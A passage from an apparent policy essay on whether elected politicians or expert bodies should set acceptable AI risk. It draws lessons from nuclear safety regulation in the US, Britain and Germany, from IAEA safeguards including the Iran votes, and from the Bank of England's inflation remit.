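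The other effects of a strict limit are large enough to be a problem. It takes revenue from developers and may delay medicines or cheaper services, while the benefit goes to everyone who would otherwise be at risk, including foreigners with no vote. It also favours some companies over others. A required evaluation costing \$10 million takes 0.1 per cent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns \$10 billion, and 20 per cent for one that earns \$50 million. A limit that covers only the most expensive models would spare the smaller company but might miss a cheap and dangerous model.

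Tucker's condition also rules out delegating choices that materially shift political power. Deciding which companies may train or sell the most capable models can change the balance of power between companies, between a government and its critics, and between states, while setting interest rates rarely does.

An earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* finds that politicians do better when public preferences are uncertain and when losers need compensation, both of which seem true of AI. But it finds that officials do better when small, powerful groups have large stakes, as AI companies do. The legislature could therefore decide how strict the limit is and how to compensate the losers, while officials apply the limit to particular companies, where lobbying would do most harm.

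The public has no settled preference about where to set a limit. Most people want to avoid a catastrophe, but that agreement is no more specific than the agreement that the environment matters, which Tucker did not think was enough. Countries also disagree about nuclear power. Germany has closed its reactors while France relies on them, but elected politicians made that choice in both countries, which left regulators with a narrower task. No country has made a comparable choice about how much AI risk to accept.

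### Whether a mistake can be undone

A central bank that raises interest rates too far can cut them at its next meeting, although some people will already have lost their jobs. A nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor it should not have licensed, but it cannot quickly clean up after an accident.

How easily a regulator can correct an overly lax rule on AI depends largely on how the developer releases the model. If customers reach it only through the developer's own servers, the regulator can order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator or parliament can recall them. An overly strict limit is easier to correct because officials can loosen it, though the delay may lead to deaths.

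Blinder's safeguard is that politicians should be able to reverse a body's decisions in extreme cases. It protects the public much less when the body permits the publication of a model's weights than when it forbids publication, because published weights cannot be withdrawn. An elected institution could require its own approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model above a certain capability threshold, and let the body decide on releases that a developer can still withdraw.

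## How nuclear safety regulators decide what risk is acceptable

Nobody can undo a serious nuclear accident, so elected institutions have good reason to control how much risk a regulator may accept. In the United States, Britain and Germany, which have all licensed reactors for decades, elected politicians decided whether to have nuclear power. But no legislature set a numerical limit on the risk, so officials, judges and the chairmen of public inquiries decided how safe reactors had to be.

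### The American commission and the word "adequate"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets companies run reactors if they give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define the phrase. Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, has interpreted it. The NRC generally presumes that a plant that meets its engineering rules is adequately safe. Those rules cover things such as cooling pumps and containment walls. For years nobody knew how much risk remained at plants that met them, and the 1975 reactor safety study was the first full attempt to estimate it.

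In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its coolant and about half the core melted. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) recounts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on safety goals because of recommendations from the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Industry took an early interest, and an NRC history covers work by the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, and General Atomic, a reactor company, before the NRC's own proposal. The commissioners issued a provisional statement in 1983 and, after an evaluation, adopted the final version in 1986.

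The goals say that a plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby, and that the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The commissioners turned "no significant risk" into a number. For someone living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit is

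$$0.001 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000} = \frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

or one in two million a year. The commissioners applied the same percentage to cancer, which killed about 2 in 1,000 people a year, and this gives 2 in a million. Engineering did not produce the 0.1 per cent. The commissioners judged that a thousandth was too small an addition to matter, and they could have defended a hundredth or a ten-thousandth in much the same way.

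Nobody can observe a risk of 1 in 2 million, so the NRC's staff work with targets for the reactor itself. If a large release of radioactive material before people can evacuate would give someone living within a mile a 3 in 100 chance of dying, such a release could happen about once in 60,000 years before the risk reached the goal (1 in 2 million divided by 3 in 100). The NRC uses a rounder and stricter target of once in 100,000 years. If damage to the core would give people within ten miles a 4 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer, core damage once in 2,000 years would just meet the cancer goal. The NRC's target of once in 10,000 years is five times stricter.

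These targets are looser than they seem because they apply to a single reactor. If 90 reactors each just met the core-damage target, the country could expect a damaged core about once a century. Most such accidents, like the one at Three Mile Island, would kill nobody quickly, so they hardly count against the health goals. The goals also leave out the loss of homes and land. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, although radiation caused no prompt deaths. The commissioners made a second value choice when they counted only deaths, and it is harder to notice than the 0.1 per cent figure.

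### Whether safety may depend on cost

The safety goals were not a regulation, but according to Travers they shaped the guidelines the NRC uses to analyse a "backfit", a change it requires in a plant it has already licensed. In 1985 the NRC made a rule that brought economic costs into these decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, challenged the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, decided in 1987, arguing that the Act barred the NRC from ever considering cost.

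The D.C. Circuit struck down the NRC's rule because it let the commission consider costs in setting the standard of adequate protection, as the court explained two years later in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The commission could still weigh costs when it required more than adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to make this distinction clear, and the court upheld it. If a plant needs a \$100 million pump to be adequately safe, the owner must install it or close the plant. If the plant is already adequately safe and the pump would make it safer still, the NRC has to show that the improvement is substantial and worth the money.

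In this ruling, judges interpreted the statute to settle a value question that Congress had left open. But they left the NRC to decide what counts as adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists also argued in the second case that the NRC had to define the term objectively, but the court held that the commission could use its technical judgement case by case. A commission that found a safety measure too expensive could therefore classify it as an improvement to an already adequate plant, and a judge would have trouble proving that cost was the reason.

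### Britain's limits and how officials reached them

Britain's nuclear regulator published its reasoning about risk because a public inquiry asked it to. Sir Frank Layfield, a lawyer, chaired the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. In his 1986 report he asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear sites, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and he wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry.

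HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to secure a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

HSE set its limits by comparing risks. It found that the highest risk of death that substantial groups of workers in any British industry ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. It then decided that the maximum for a member of the public had to be at least ten times lower, or 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE suggested that nobody need spend money to reduce a risk of 1 in a million, because it was about the same as the risk of electrocution at home and did not make people change their behaviour.

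Between the two limits, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and the closer the risk is to the upper limit, the more it must spend. Suppose 1,000 neighbours each face a 1 in 20,000 risk of death each year, and a filter would halve it. Over 40 years the filter would prevent one death on average. If it costs £6 million and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the company would probably have to install it, because a cost of three times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate when the risk is this high. Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable" into the law in 1974, but left regulators and courts to decide the value of a life and how far costs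 must exceed benefits to be grossly disproportionate.

The second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, shows that outsiders could influence the risk limits. Its chairman, Michael Barnes, a lawyer who had heard objectors' evidence, suggested 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure, which was ten times stricter, as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. It noted that this benchmark was "broadly achievable and measurable", meaning that the industry could already meet it.

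Ministers left the figures to HSE. When an MP asked in March 1988 what the government would do about the document, the energy secretary replied that it was HSE's document and that a supervisory commission would consider the comments (Hansard 1988). The following year, a minister declined to give evidence on tolerable risk to the Hinkley inquiry because HSE had already done so (Hansard 1989).

HSE was more hesitant to set a limit for large accidents than for the risk to one person. In 1988 it had proposed that a programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable if it caused one considerable accident in 10,000 years. In 1992 it concluded that nobody could set a ceiling for a whole programme from risk estimates alone, partly because the ceiling depended on how much benefit society saw in nuclear power. It left the weighing of benefits and risks to Parliament and the public. That is a sensible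 division, but HSE did not quite keep to it. By its own definition a risk is tolerable only in return for a benefit, so setting the maximum risk to one person at 1 in 10,000 a year already assumes that the benefit of a large industrial plant can be worth that much danger.

The British and American figures look very different, mostly because they measure different things. Britain's upper limit is 200 times the American goal for prompt deaths, but it is the most risk HSE would allow, while the American figure is an aim. The British limit also covers cancers from normal operation. Britain's lower limit, below which a company need not reduce the risk further, is only twice the American figure.

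### Kalkar and the German parliament

Germany took a different route, and its highest court directly addressed who should choose. The German Atomic Energy Act lets authorities license a nuclear installation only if the company takes every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In 1972 the authorities issued a first permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses, and that fuel is plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued.

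A German regional appeals court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for breeder reactors. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) summarises the court's view that the law, in so far as it allowed these reactors, breached the separation of powers and parliamentary democracy. The court referred the question to the German Constitutional Court, which upheld the law in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

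The judges held that only the legislature could decide to permit nuclear power, because the decision was so far-reaching for citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. Parliament had done so by passing the Act, and did not also have to declare that it accepted the risks of breeder reactors. But the executive could decide how much residual risk to accept, meaning the risk that remains after every necessary precaution. The court thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to assess risk and keep adjusting the safety measures. Its one condition was that the more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability must be.

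The judges also defended the law's vagueness. A legislature can refer to generally recognised technical rules, which are easy to identify but lag behind new technology, or to the state of the art, which is more current but harder for courts to establish. It can also require the latest scientific knowledge, as the Act did, which forces the authorities to keep up. The court thought a fixed figure would make people less safe because it would stay the same while knowledge improved. The same objection applies to writing an AI threshold into a statute.

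Under the ruling, the constitution might also oblige parliament to reconsider its original policy if new developments called it into question. Four months later, the Bundestag's agenda for 14 December included the Kalkar reactor and a motion for a commission of inquiry (Bundestag, 1978). Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which by then opposed nuclear power, withheld the operating permit. The project ended in 1991 without the reactor producing any electricity.

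Parliament eventually reversed its basic choice to use nuclear power too. After Fukushima, the German government's expert Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were in some respects more robust than the Japanese one. A separate ethics commission, whose members included church leaders and social scientists, recommended abandoning nuclear power within a decade. The Bundestag voted for a phase-out by a large majority, and the amendment became law on 31 July 2011. The evidence about German reactors had changed little, but elected politicians had become less willing to accept the risk. Power companies sued over their property rights, and the court largely upheld the statute in *Constitutional Court judgement re Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016). The last three plants closed in 2023.

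### Which choices the experts made

| Choice | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to have nuclear power | Congress | Parliament and ministers, with a public inquiry into a new station | Parliament, which later ended it |
| How much risk is too much | The NRC's commissioners | HSE, after inquiries and public comment | Licensing authorities, with no single figure |
| Whether cost counts | A court, interpreting the Act | Parliament in general terms, then regulators and courts | Parliament, by requiring every necessary precaution |
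| Whether a plant complies | NRC staff | HSE's inspectors | Licensing authorities |

Nuclear regulation does not fit step 2 of the delegation argument, which lets experts choose only the means. The legislatures stated an aim such as "adequate protection", and the experts then decided how much protection was adequate, which is part of the aim.

Defenders of the experts can say that the experts took their numbers from risks people already run. A citizen who knows no physics can understand a thousandth of the ordinary risk of an accident, so publishing the figure partly answers Lafont's objection to blind deference. But HSE itself warned that the same probability of death from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone. People may reasonably object more to a danger someone else imposes on them than to one they choose, and no statistic shows how much more.

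They can also argue that legislators could have changed any of these figures and did not. This argument has some force, especially in Germany, where parliament debated nuclear power repeatedly and finally abolished it. It is weaker for the American safety goals, because few voters can have heard of them. Objectors won changes through the courts and the inquiries, which is evidence for step 4, but they needed organised groups, long hearings and regulators who had published something to challenge.

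An AI body could easily copy the 0.1 per cent rule, but it would struggle to show that a model met it. Reactor engineers can estimate the risk from a whole plant by combining the measured failure rates of its pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records of how often an AI model's safeguards fail against someone trying to cause a disaster.

### What changed at the American commission in 2025 and 2026

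The American arrangement depended on presidents not interfering with the commissioners. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set deadlines for licensing decisions. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden, without alleging misconduct. Hanson's term ran until 2029, and the statute gave him the same protection from dismissal as the FTC's commissioners, which is unlikely to survive *Trump v. Slaughter*.

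The order's effect on acceptable risk is clearest for radiation. For about 50 years the NRC had combined fixed dose limits with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), similar to Britain's ALARP. The duty makes sense if every dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer, as the linear no-threshold model assumes. The order required the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider limits below which radiation would count as safe.

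In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its model, which assumes no safe threshold for radiation, but drop the duty to reduce small doses. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC found no adequate scientific support for a safe threshold and considered the existing dose limits sufficient for adequate protection. The NRC's experts therefore did not change their position on the science. But if small doses still carry some risk, dropping the duty to reduce them means deciding that reducing them is not worth the effort. This change in risk tolerance came from a president's order. The 1987 ruling seems to allow it, because regulators may consider cost when requiring protection beyond what is adequate.

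HSE's figures give an idea of what ALARA adds. HSE equates a yearly dose of 1 to 5 millisieverts with a risk of death between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The American limit for the public is 0.1 rem, or 1 millisievert, so a person who received that dose every year would face a risk of about 1 in 20,000. The limit for workers is 5 rem, or 50 millisieverts, which on the same scale carries a risk of about 1 in 400, well above the 1 in 1,000 that HSE thought just tolerable. Real doses are far lower, and the main dispute is over how far they would rise without ALARA.

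Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He said that the uncertainty was hard on reactor designers and that the reforms responded to urgent demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that companies would lose an incentive to keep protecting workers and the public. In KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, the industry's chief nuclear officer said that plants would continue to keep doses low. Nieh's argument has democratic as well as practical merit, because legislators can check a fixed limit more easily, as Tucker said of bank capital. But the limits date from a system in which ALARA kept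 most people's doses far below them.

Other changes affect who can question the NRC's decisions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new rules for contested licensing hearings in cases from 3 December 2026. The rules set strict deadlines, under which even the most complex cases should usually fit an 18-month schedule. The NRC dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, a restriction that would have hurt local objectors most. A short schedule will be easier for a company that has spent years on its application than for its neighbours, though faster hearings are not necessarily worse.

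The NRC is also narrowing the work of its outside experts. Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1957 to review reactor safety independently. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that, under a rule the NRC published in November 2026, the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals and would lose its power to recommend new rules and receive a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change, and that Nieh says it focuses the experts on new designs and serious safety questions.

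Staff losses may matter as much as any of these rules, because an agency can keep its formal safety standard and still lose the people who could tell whether a plant meets it. The first major change to reactor regulations under the order, in October 2026, lets companies reuse safety evidence from reactors that the energy and defence departments have already authorised. The NRC says it will still review each application independently, but Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the staff who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.

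None of this has changed the words "adequate protection", which only Congress can amend. The push for speed came from Congress as well as the president, since Congress had told the NRC in 2024 to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. By November 2026 the House had passed a bill to write the order's cuts to the advisory committee into law, but the Senate had not yet passed it. If it becomes law, a later president will need Congress to agree to restore the committee's old role.

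## What the IAEA secretariat decides and what states keep for themselves

A parliament can change its national nuclear regulator's standards, even if it rarely does, but no parliament has authority over all the states that might build nuclear weapons. Those states have agreed that international officials will check the facts and that governments will decide what to do about them. Advocates of an international AI body often cite the IAEA as a model, but its officials decide less than the comparison suggests.

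### Who does what

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are the IAEA's inspections and checks of their records. Each country signs its own safeguards agreement with the agency. Only states can change the IAEA's founding Statute. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference, where every member has one vote, and then acceptance by two-thirds of the members under their own constitutional procedures.

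The secretariat's staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. But the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval, and has authority over him. The rules therefore protect the staff from individual governments but not from governments acting together through the Board. The outgoing Board gives 13 of the 35 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The Board settles most questions by simple majority.

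Inspectors who find a breach must report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it must tell the state to correct the breach and report the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It may also cut off the agency's assistance, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this procedure "clear, straightforward, and automatic" in theory. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to then. Iran's case, one of the six, shows how much room the procedure leaves for politics.

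### Iran in 2005 and 2025

In November 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it processed and stored that material. The Board took almost two years to rule that this was non-compliance. Its resolution of 24 September 2005, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, based the finding on the 2003 report and acknowledged that Iran had since made good progress in correcting its breaches. But diplomacy had worsened, as Iran had resumed uranium work that it had suspended voluntarily and had ignored the Board's request to stop again.

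In the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General´s Press Statement on Iran* (2005), ElBaradei told reporters that he had reported breaches and that judging whether they amounted to non-compliance was up to the Board. He called the decision whether to involve the Security Council "clearly a policy judgement" and declined to comment on the Board's wisdom. The Board put off involving the Council until February 2006, according to Newsday.

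Two decades later the secretariat, under Rafael Grossi, reported that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three places. Inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and Iran had not given a technically credible explanation. On 12 June 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board again found Iran in non-compliance and put off deciding when to report it to the Security Council, in almost the same words as in 2005. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The Board let four more meetings pass before it reported Iran to the Council in September 2026.

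The IAEA (2005) published the first vote count below. The Board held the other votes behind closed doors, and those counts come from diplomats cited in AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) and Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Iran is in non-compliance, with the report to follow |
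| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Iran is in non-compliance, with the report to follow |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Report the 2025 finding to the Security Council |

The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed both recent resolutions, including the 2025 one that postponed the report. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they told the Board that reporting was mandatory and that the inspectors "have done their job". According to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*, Iran's ambassador called the 2026 resolution a "political tool" and said that the American and Israeli attacks had made inspections impossible. The attacks cannot explain what Iran failed to declare before them, but they make it harder to blame Iran alone for the lack of access since. Russia and China voted against the resolution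 and can veto any action in the Security Council.

The Board's delays are defensible. ElBaradei welcomed the 2005 delay because it gave negotiators time. If reports went to the Security Council automatically, inspectors' findings would trigger the process that can end in sanctions, and governments would have more reason to pressure inspectors. The drawback is that the Board now performs a legal duty only when it suits a majority of its member governments.

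Citizens do not necessarily control a decision just because states do. Some governments on the Board have never faced a free election. A voter in a democracy can influence one of the Board's 35 votes, and only in years when her country has a seat. A state that disputes the Board's reading of the Statute can go to the International Court of Justice, but a citizen cannot. For step 4 of the delegation argument, the IAEA is therefore good evidence that governments can hold experts to an aim and weaker evidence that the public can.

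Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Board could act if the agency was unable to verify that nobody had diverted material to weapons. It did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency was still unable to verify this in November 2026. Inspectors with incomplete evidence have to lean towards either false alarms or missed diversions, which is a problem of inductive risk. The states settled it in advance by putting the burden of proof on the inspected country.

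### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The standard safeguards agreement, which states negotiated in the early 1970s, aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in good time, but states did not specify how much is significant. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the agency's definition, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which uranium-235 makes up at least 20 per cent. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacture. An expert group that advises the agency recommended them with a country's first weapon in mind, and the agency traced the underlying amounts to a 1967 United Nations document.

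In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a weapon needs far less material than the IAEA assumes. They wanted the IAEA to cut both figures to about an eighth. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats this proposal. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

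One reason for keeping the figures is that they were meant to set how large a loss the agency's inspections should be able to detect, not the minimum needed for a bomb. A state that diverts a smaller amount still breaks its promise. The other reason is money. Moore writes that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often from an agency that is chronically short of funds, which makes any change "politically charged".

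The second reason is a trade-off between the chance of missing a diversion and the cost of more thorough inspections, not a matter of physics. The American nuclear commission similarly weighed the cost of safety improvements at reactors. Experts proposed the figures, but governments keep them in place by controlling the budget, which the Board must approve by a two-thirds majority.

The figures also affect how the public understands a crisis. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which contains at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. Dividing that by 25 gives the "10 nuclear weapons" in news reports. Using Cochran and Paine's figure, the same stock would be enough for more than 80 weapons.

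### The dispute over the state-level concept

Inspectors used to follow a checklist for each type of nuclear facility, whatever country it was in. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The Board then decided that the agency should also check whether a country's declarations were complete. In 1997 the Board approved a model for an additional protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access and binds only the states that accept it.

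The secretariat developed the next change itself. Under its "state-level concept", it would look at a country's nuclear activities as a whole, work out how the country could obtain material for a weapon, and concentrate on those routes. An internal document would set out the plan for each country. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives efficiency as one motive, because in five years the agency had taken on 14 per cent more nuclear material and 136 more sites without a matching increase in resources.

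From 2012, governments began to object to the new approach. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American think tank, they asked which countries it would cover, whether the agency could check so much data, and whether the agency's investigation of Iran was a trial run for everyone else. Russia raised the most objections. A checklist treats similar plants alike, but under the new approach officials would decide which countries to watch more closely. They could also use information from third parties, possibly including a rival's intelligence service.

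In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, Berdennikov (2014) accepted that the Director General carries out safeguards agreements but denied that this was the secretariat's "exclusive responsibility". He made the constitutional argument that governments could set the main parameters through the Board and the General Conference, and said this mattered more once inspections were "tailor-made" for each state. Whatever Russia's motives, this is a standard democratic worry about delegation. The secretariat had widened its own discretion, and the states that gave it the job wanted to approve the change.

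Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer, warned in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that some governments were challenging the agency's authority to look for undeclared material at all. If they succeeded, inspectors would go back to checking only what a country chose to show them.

The secretariat and governments settled the dispute through consultation. The General Conference asked for a report in 2012, the 2013 report raised more questions, and the secretariat held six technical meetings with governments between January and July 2014. In August it promised that the approach would create no new rights or obligations and that it would not judge a country's intentions in its analysis. It also listed the only six factors it would use to distinguish between countries, such as the type of safeguards agreement and the country's technical capabilities.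 It promised to consult each country about the plan for that country and to keep the Board informed.

The Board then "took note" of the document, as a delegate to the United Nations General Assembly recalled with approval that autumn. Taking note is weaker than approving, so the secretariat could continue with its method while critics could say they had never endorsed it. Some governments wanted firmer commitments. According to IAEA (2014), the record of a General Conference committee, Brazil proposed writing points from the discussions into that year's resolution.

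The secretariat kept most of its discretion but had to explain it in writing. One of the six factors, how far a country cooperates, still calls for judgement. The report was restricted, and the public could read it only because a law blog posted it.

### What an AI body could copy

An international AI body could likewise separate reporting a fact from finding a breach. Its inspectors might report that a data centre had trained a model with a certain capability, and governments would then decide whether this broke a treaty and how to respond. States may be more willing to admit inspectors who cannot punish them. The treaty could also put the burden of proof on the inspected state, so that a government that refused to open a data centre would be in breach without anyone having to prove what was inside. If inspectors could choose which countries or companies to examine most closely, it would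 be better for states to agree on a closed list of factors for that choice at the start than after a two-year dispute.

The IAEA Board's process would be too slow for AI. The Board took about 15 months to report its 2025 finding, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights in hours. An AI treaty could let the head of the secretariat suspend a model's release for a few weeks. The suspension would then lapse unless governments confirmed it. The European securities regulator may impose similar temporary bans. The IAEA's Director General has no such power over a state's nuclear programme, and governments that argued for two years about how to plan inspections would probably be reluctant to grant it.

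### Where the comparison fails

The IAEA's inspectors enforce a prohibition that states have already agreed on. Governments have argued about whether Iran diverted material and what to do about it, but nearly all of them accept that a country that promised not to build nuclear weapons must not build them. No comparable treaty defines a forbidden AI model. If governments told an AI secretariat to look for "dangerous" models, its staff would have to decide which models were prohibited before they could check for violations. Under the delegation argument, this arrangement would fail at step 1.

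Nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model, but that is only a proxy for what the model can do. Experts have disagreed by a factor of eight about how much nuclear material is enough to matter, even though the physics is well understood. Disagreement about how much computation is enough is likely to be wider.

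The countries that matter most in AI would also be hard to inspect on the IAEA model. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and their agreements with the IAEA cover only selected facilities. The United States and China, where the companies with the most capable models are based, would be the equivalent of those five. If an AI body copied the IAEA's rules for Board seats, which favour technically advanced countries, both countries would help judge every case.

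National authorities, not the IAEA, decide how much risk from nuclear technology is acceptable, including how safe a plant must be. The agency writes safety standards, but these bind a country's own reactors only if the country asks for them or accepts them as a condition of the agency's help. In setting its figure for a significant quantity, the agency does implicitly judge how much undetected diversion to tolerate, but only in support of a prohibition that states chose themselves. An AI body that set capability thresholds would decide how dangerous a model may be before anyone has to stop, and states have never given the IAEA a comparable power.

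## Can politicians set the acceptable risk and experts choose the means?

The IAEA's inspectors do not have to decide whether a country may build nuclear weapons, because states settled that in a treaty. Many people who favour expert regulation of AI want a similar division within a country, with elected politicians deciding how much risk is acceptable and experts working out which models exceed it. This would move the value choices from step 2 of the delegation argument to step 1. Central banks have worked under a similar arrangement for decades, so their record gives some idea of how much politicians can settle in advance.

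### The Chancellor's letter to the Bank of England

The terms for this compromise come from Debelle and Fischer, who distinguished goal independence from instrument independence, the freedom to choose only the means. In 1994 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government described its goal precisely. The Federal Reserve had considerable goal independence as well, because Congress had given it a vague mandate.

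Debelle and Fischer argued that a central bank should choose its instruments but not its goals. An insulated bank with an inflation goal tends to worry too much about inflation and too little about lost output, so elected representatives should settle that trade-off and hold the bank to it. They also found that among 17 industrial countries, low inflation went with a legal duty to pursue monetary stability and with freedom over instruments, while rules about appointments made no clear difference. The sample was small and the estimates imprecise, but the results suggest that a written goal explains some of the low inflation that people credit to insulation.

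British monetary policy is the best-known example of this division. According to HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025), the Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, sets out the definition in a letter to the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2 per cent in October 2026. If inflation goes above 3 per cent or below 1 per cent, the Bank's Governor must write him an open letter explaining why.

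An annual remit is unusual. Other countries review theirs perhaps every five years, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). The target has stayed at 2 per cent for more than twenty years, although the commitment argument suggests that a Chancellor would be tempted to raise it before an election. A Chancellor would have to raise it in a published letter, which is probably enough of a deterrent.

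The remit leaves one large choice open. When energy prices jump, the committee can bring inflation back to 2 per cent quickly by raising interest rates sharply, or slowly with less damage to output and jobs. Harrison and Waldron (2026), in *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, describe the committee as trying to minimise

$$(\pi - 2)^2 + \lambda y^2$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $y$ is the percentage gap between output and its normal level, and $\lambda$ is the weight the committee gives to output. (This is the simplest form, for a single period.) Suppose an energy shock would push inflation to 4 per cent if output stayed normal, and each 1 per cent of output that the committee sacrifices lowers inflation by half a point. These numbers are illustrative.

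| Weight on output ($\lambda$) | Inflation | Output below normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 0.25 | 3.0 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 1 | 3.6 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Every row except perhaps the first is a defensible reading of a 2 per cent target that allows temporary deviations. The first may not be, because the Chancellor also asks the committee to avoid "undesirable volatility in output". Yet the recession in the first row is five times as deep as in the last. Harrison and Waldron, writing for the Bank, call the remit an "incomplete contract" that leaves the committee discretion "over precisely what it is seeking to achieve". Politicians therefore set the inflation target, while the Bank settles most of the trade-off that Debelle and Fischer wanted to keep away from an insulated bank.

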